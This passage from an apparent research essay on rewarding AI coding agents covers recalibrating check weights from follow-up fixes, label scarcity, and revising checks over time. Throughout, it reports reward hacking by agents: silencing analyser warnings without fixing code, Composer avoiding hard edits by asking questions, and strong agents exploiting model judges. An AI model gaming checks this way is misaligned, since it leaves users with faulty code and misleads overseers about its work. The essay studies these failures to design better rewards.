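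Masud and colleagues propose that papers on rewards for coding report similar evidence: how closely rankings by the proxy match rankings by the true outcome, whether the proxy and the outcome diverge during training, and how removing each part of the reward affects the outcome.

None of the training studies described so far counted defects after a merge, and I found no other study that did. Cursor's training on users' reactions comes closest. In a comparison with real users, Jackson and colleagues found that the updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are real outcomes, but they are observed early and don't measure defects directly. The timeout patch could do well on both, because an edit that fails silently is likely to stay in the code and unlikely to draw an immediate complaint.

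### Recalibrating the weights from later fixes

Once follow-up fixes start to arrive, a developer can use them to adjust the reward. The training program stores each submission's scores when it is merged. Months later, the developer labels the submission as faulty or sound and fits a model such as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ),

where *p* is the probability of a follow-up fix and *b*ᵢ measures how much a poor score on check *i* raises it. The next round of training uses −*p* as the reward. If agents have learned to remove analyser warnings without fixing anything, the warnings stop predicting repairs and their weight should fall towards zero.

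Labels are scarce, however. A thousand merged changes contain about 45 with a verified fix, which is barely enough to estimate four weights, let alone learn which combinations of scores are dangerous. A check's weight is even harder to estimate when the check decides what gets merged. If a gate rejects every submission that fails a hidden test, all the merged code has passed, and we can't tell from the records how much a failure would have mattered. A developer could have people review a few rejected submissions and merge the ones that look sound, but that sample would still leave out the code that reviewers turned down.

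The labels also describe older, usually weaker agents. A weaker agent might mostly forget requirements, while its successor meets every stated requirement but changes behaviour that nobody mentioned. Giving recent labels more weight would help, but it would leave even fewer faulty changes to learn from. The checks' weights could also oscillate. When a check's weight falls, training rewards the agent less for gaming it, so the check becomes informative again and its weight rises.

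Agents can also influence the labels by disguising their own repairs or avoiding risky work. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making difficult edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

Users' replies are a more plentiful source of labels. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a language model to label more than half a million rounds of conversation between engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative about the assistant's work and 3.5% were positive. Training on these labels produced a 59.8% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations. But users can only object to problems they have noticed, and few would test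 a malformed timeout before replying.

### Rebuilding the checks as agents improve

Recalibration changes how much each check counts, but not what it can detect. The Qwen Team argues that developers must keep rebuilding the checks, and that a good check must be practical to run during training, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to game. Unit tests are practical to run and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language-model judges are also practical to run and cover more, but a strong agent can exploit them. Human experts are reliable but too slow for training.

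The team describes a repeating cycle. A new check helps the agent improve until the agent learns to exploit it or gets full marks so often that the scores no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. Developers then have to strengthen the check before the agent can improve further. The team's main example is the shortcut monitor, whose list they kept extending during training. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking as Composer 2.5 became more skilled.

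Revising a check doesn't always improve it. The Qwen Team tested five versions of the instructions for a model that judged whole programs. Earlier versions let the judge rely on reading code without running it, or repair a program before scoring it. The judge picked the best of up to four programs 57.9% of the time with the first version and 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth version added more detailed rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%. Developers therefore need labelled examples to compare each new version with the last.

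The main objection to changing the checks is that it becomes hard to tell whether the agent has improved. Suppose an agent averages 0.80 in March, the developer then adds tests of malformed inputs, and the next agent averages 0.72 in June. The June agent looks worse, but if the March agent's saved submissions score only 0.60 with the new tests, the June agent is better by 0.12 on the same tests. Scores can also rise when the code is no better, if a new version of a check is more lenient.

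A developer can limit this problem by changing the checks on a schedule, keeping every old version, and rescoring saved submissions whenever a check changes. A separate benchmark also helps until it leaks into training data, as SWE-bench Verified did. Follow-up fixes stay useful longer because new code keeps producing new ones. To compare agents trained a year apart, the developer would have to use the same time window and the same rules for linking fixes to changes, and account for differences in the work each agent was given.
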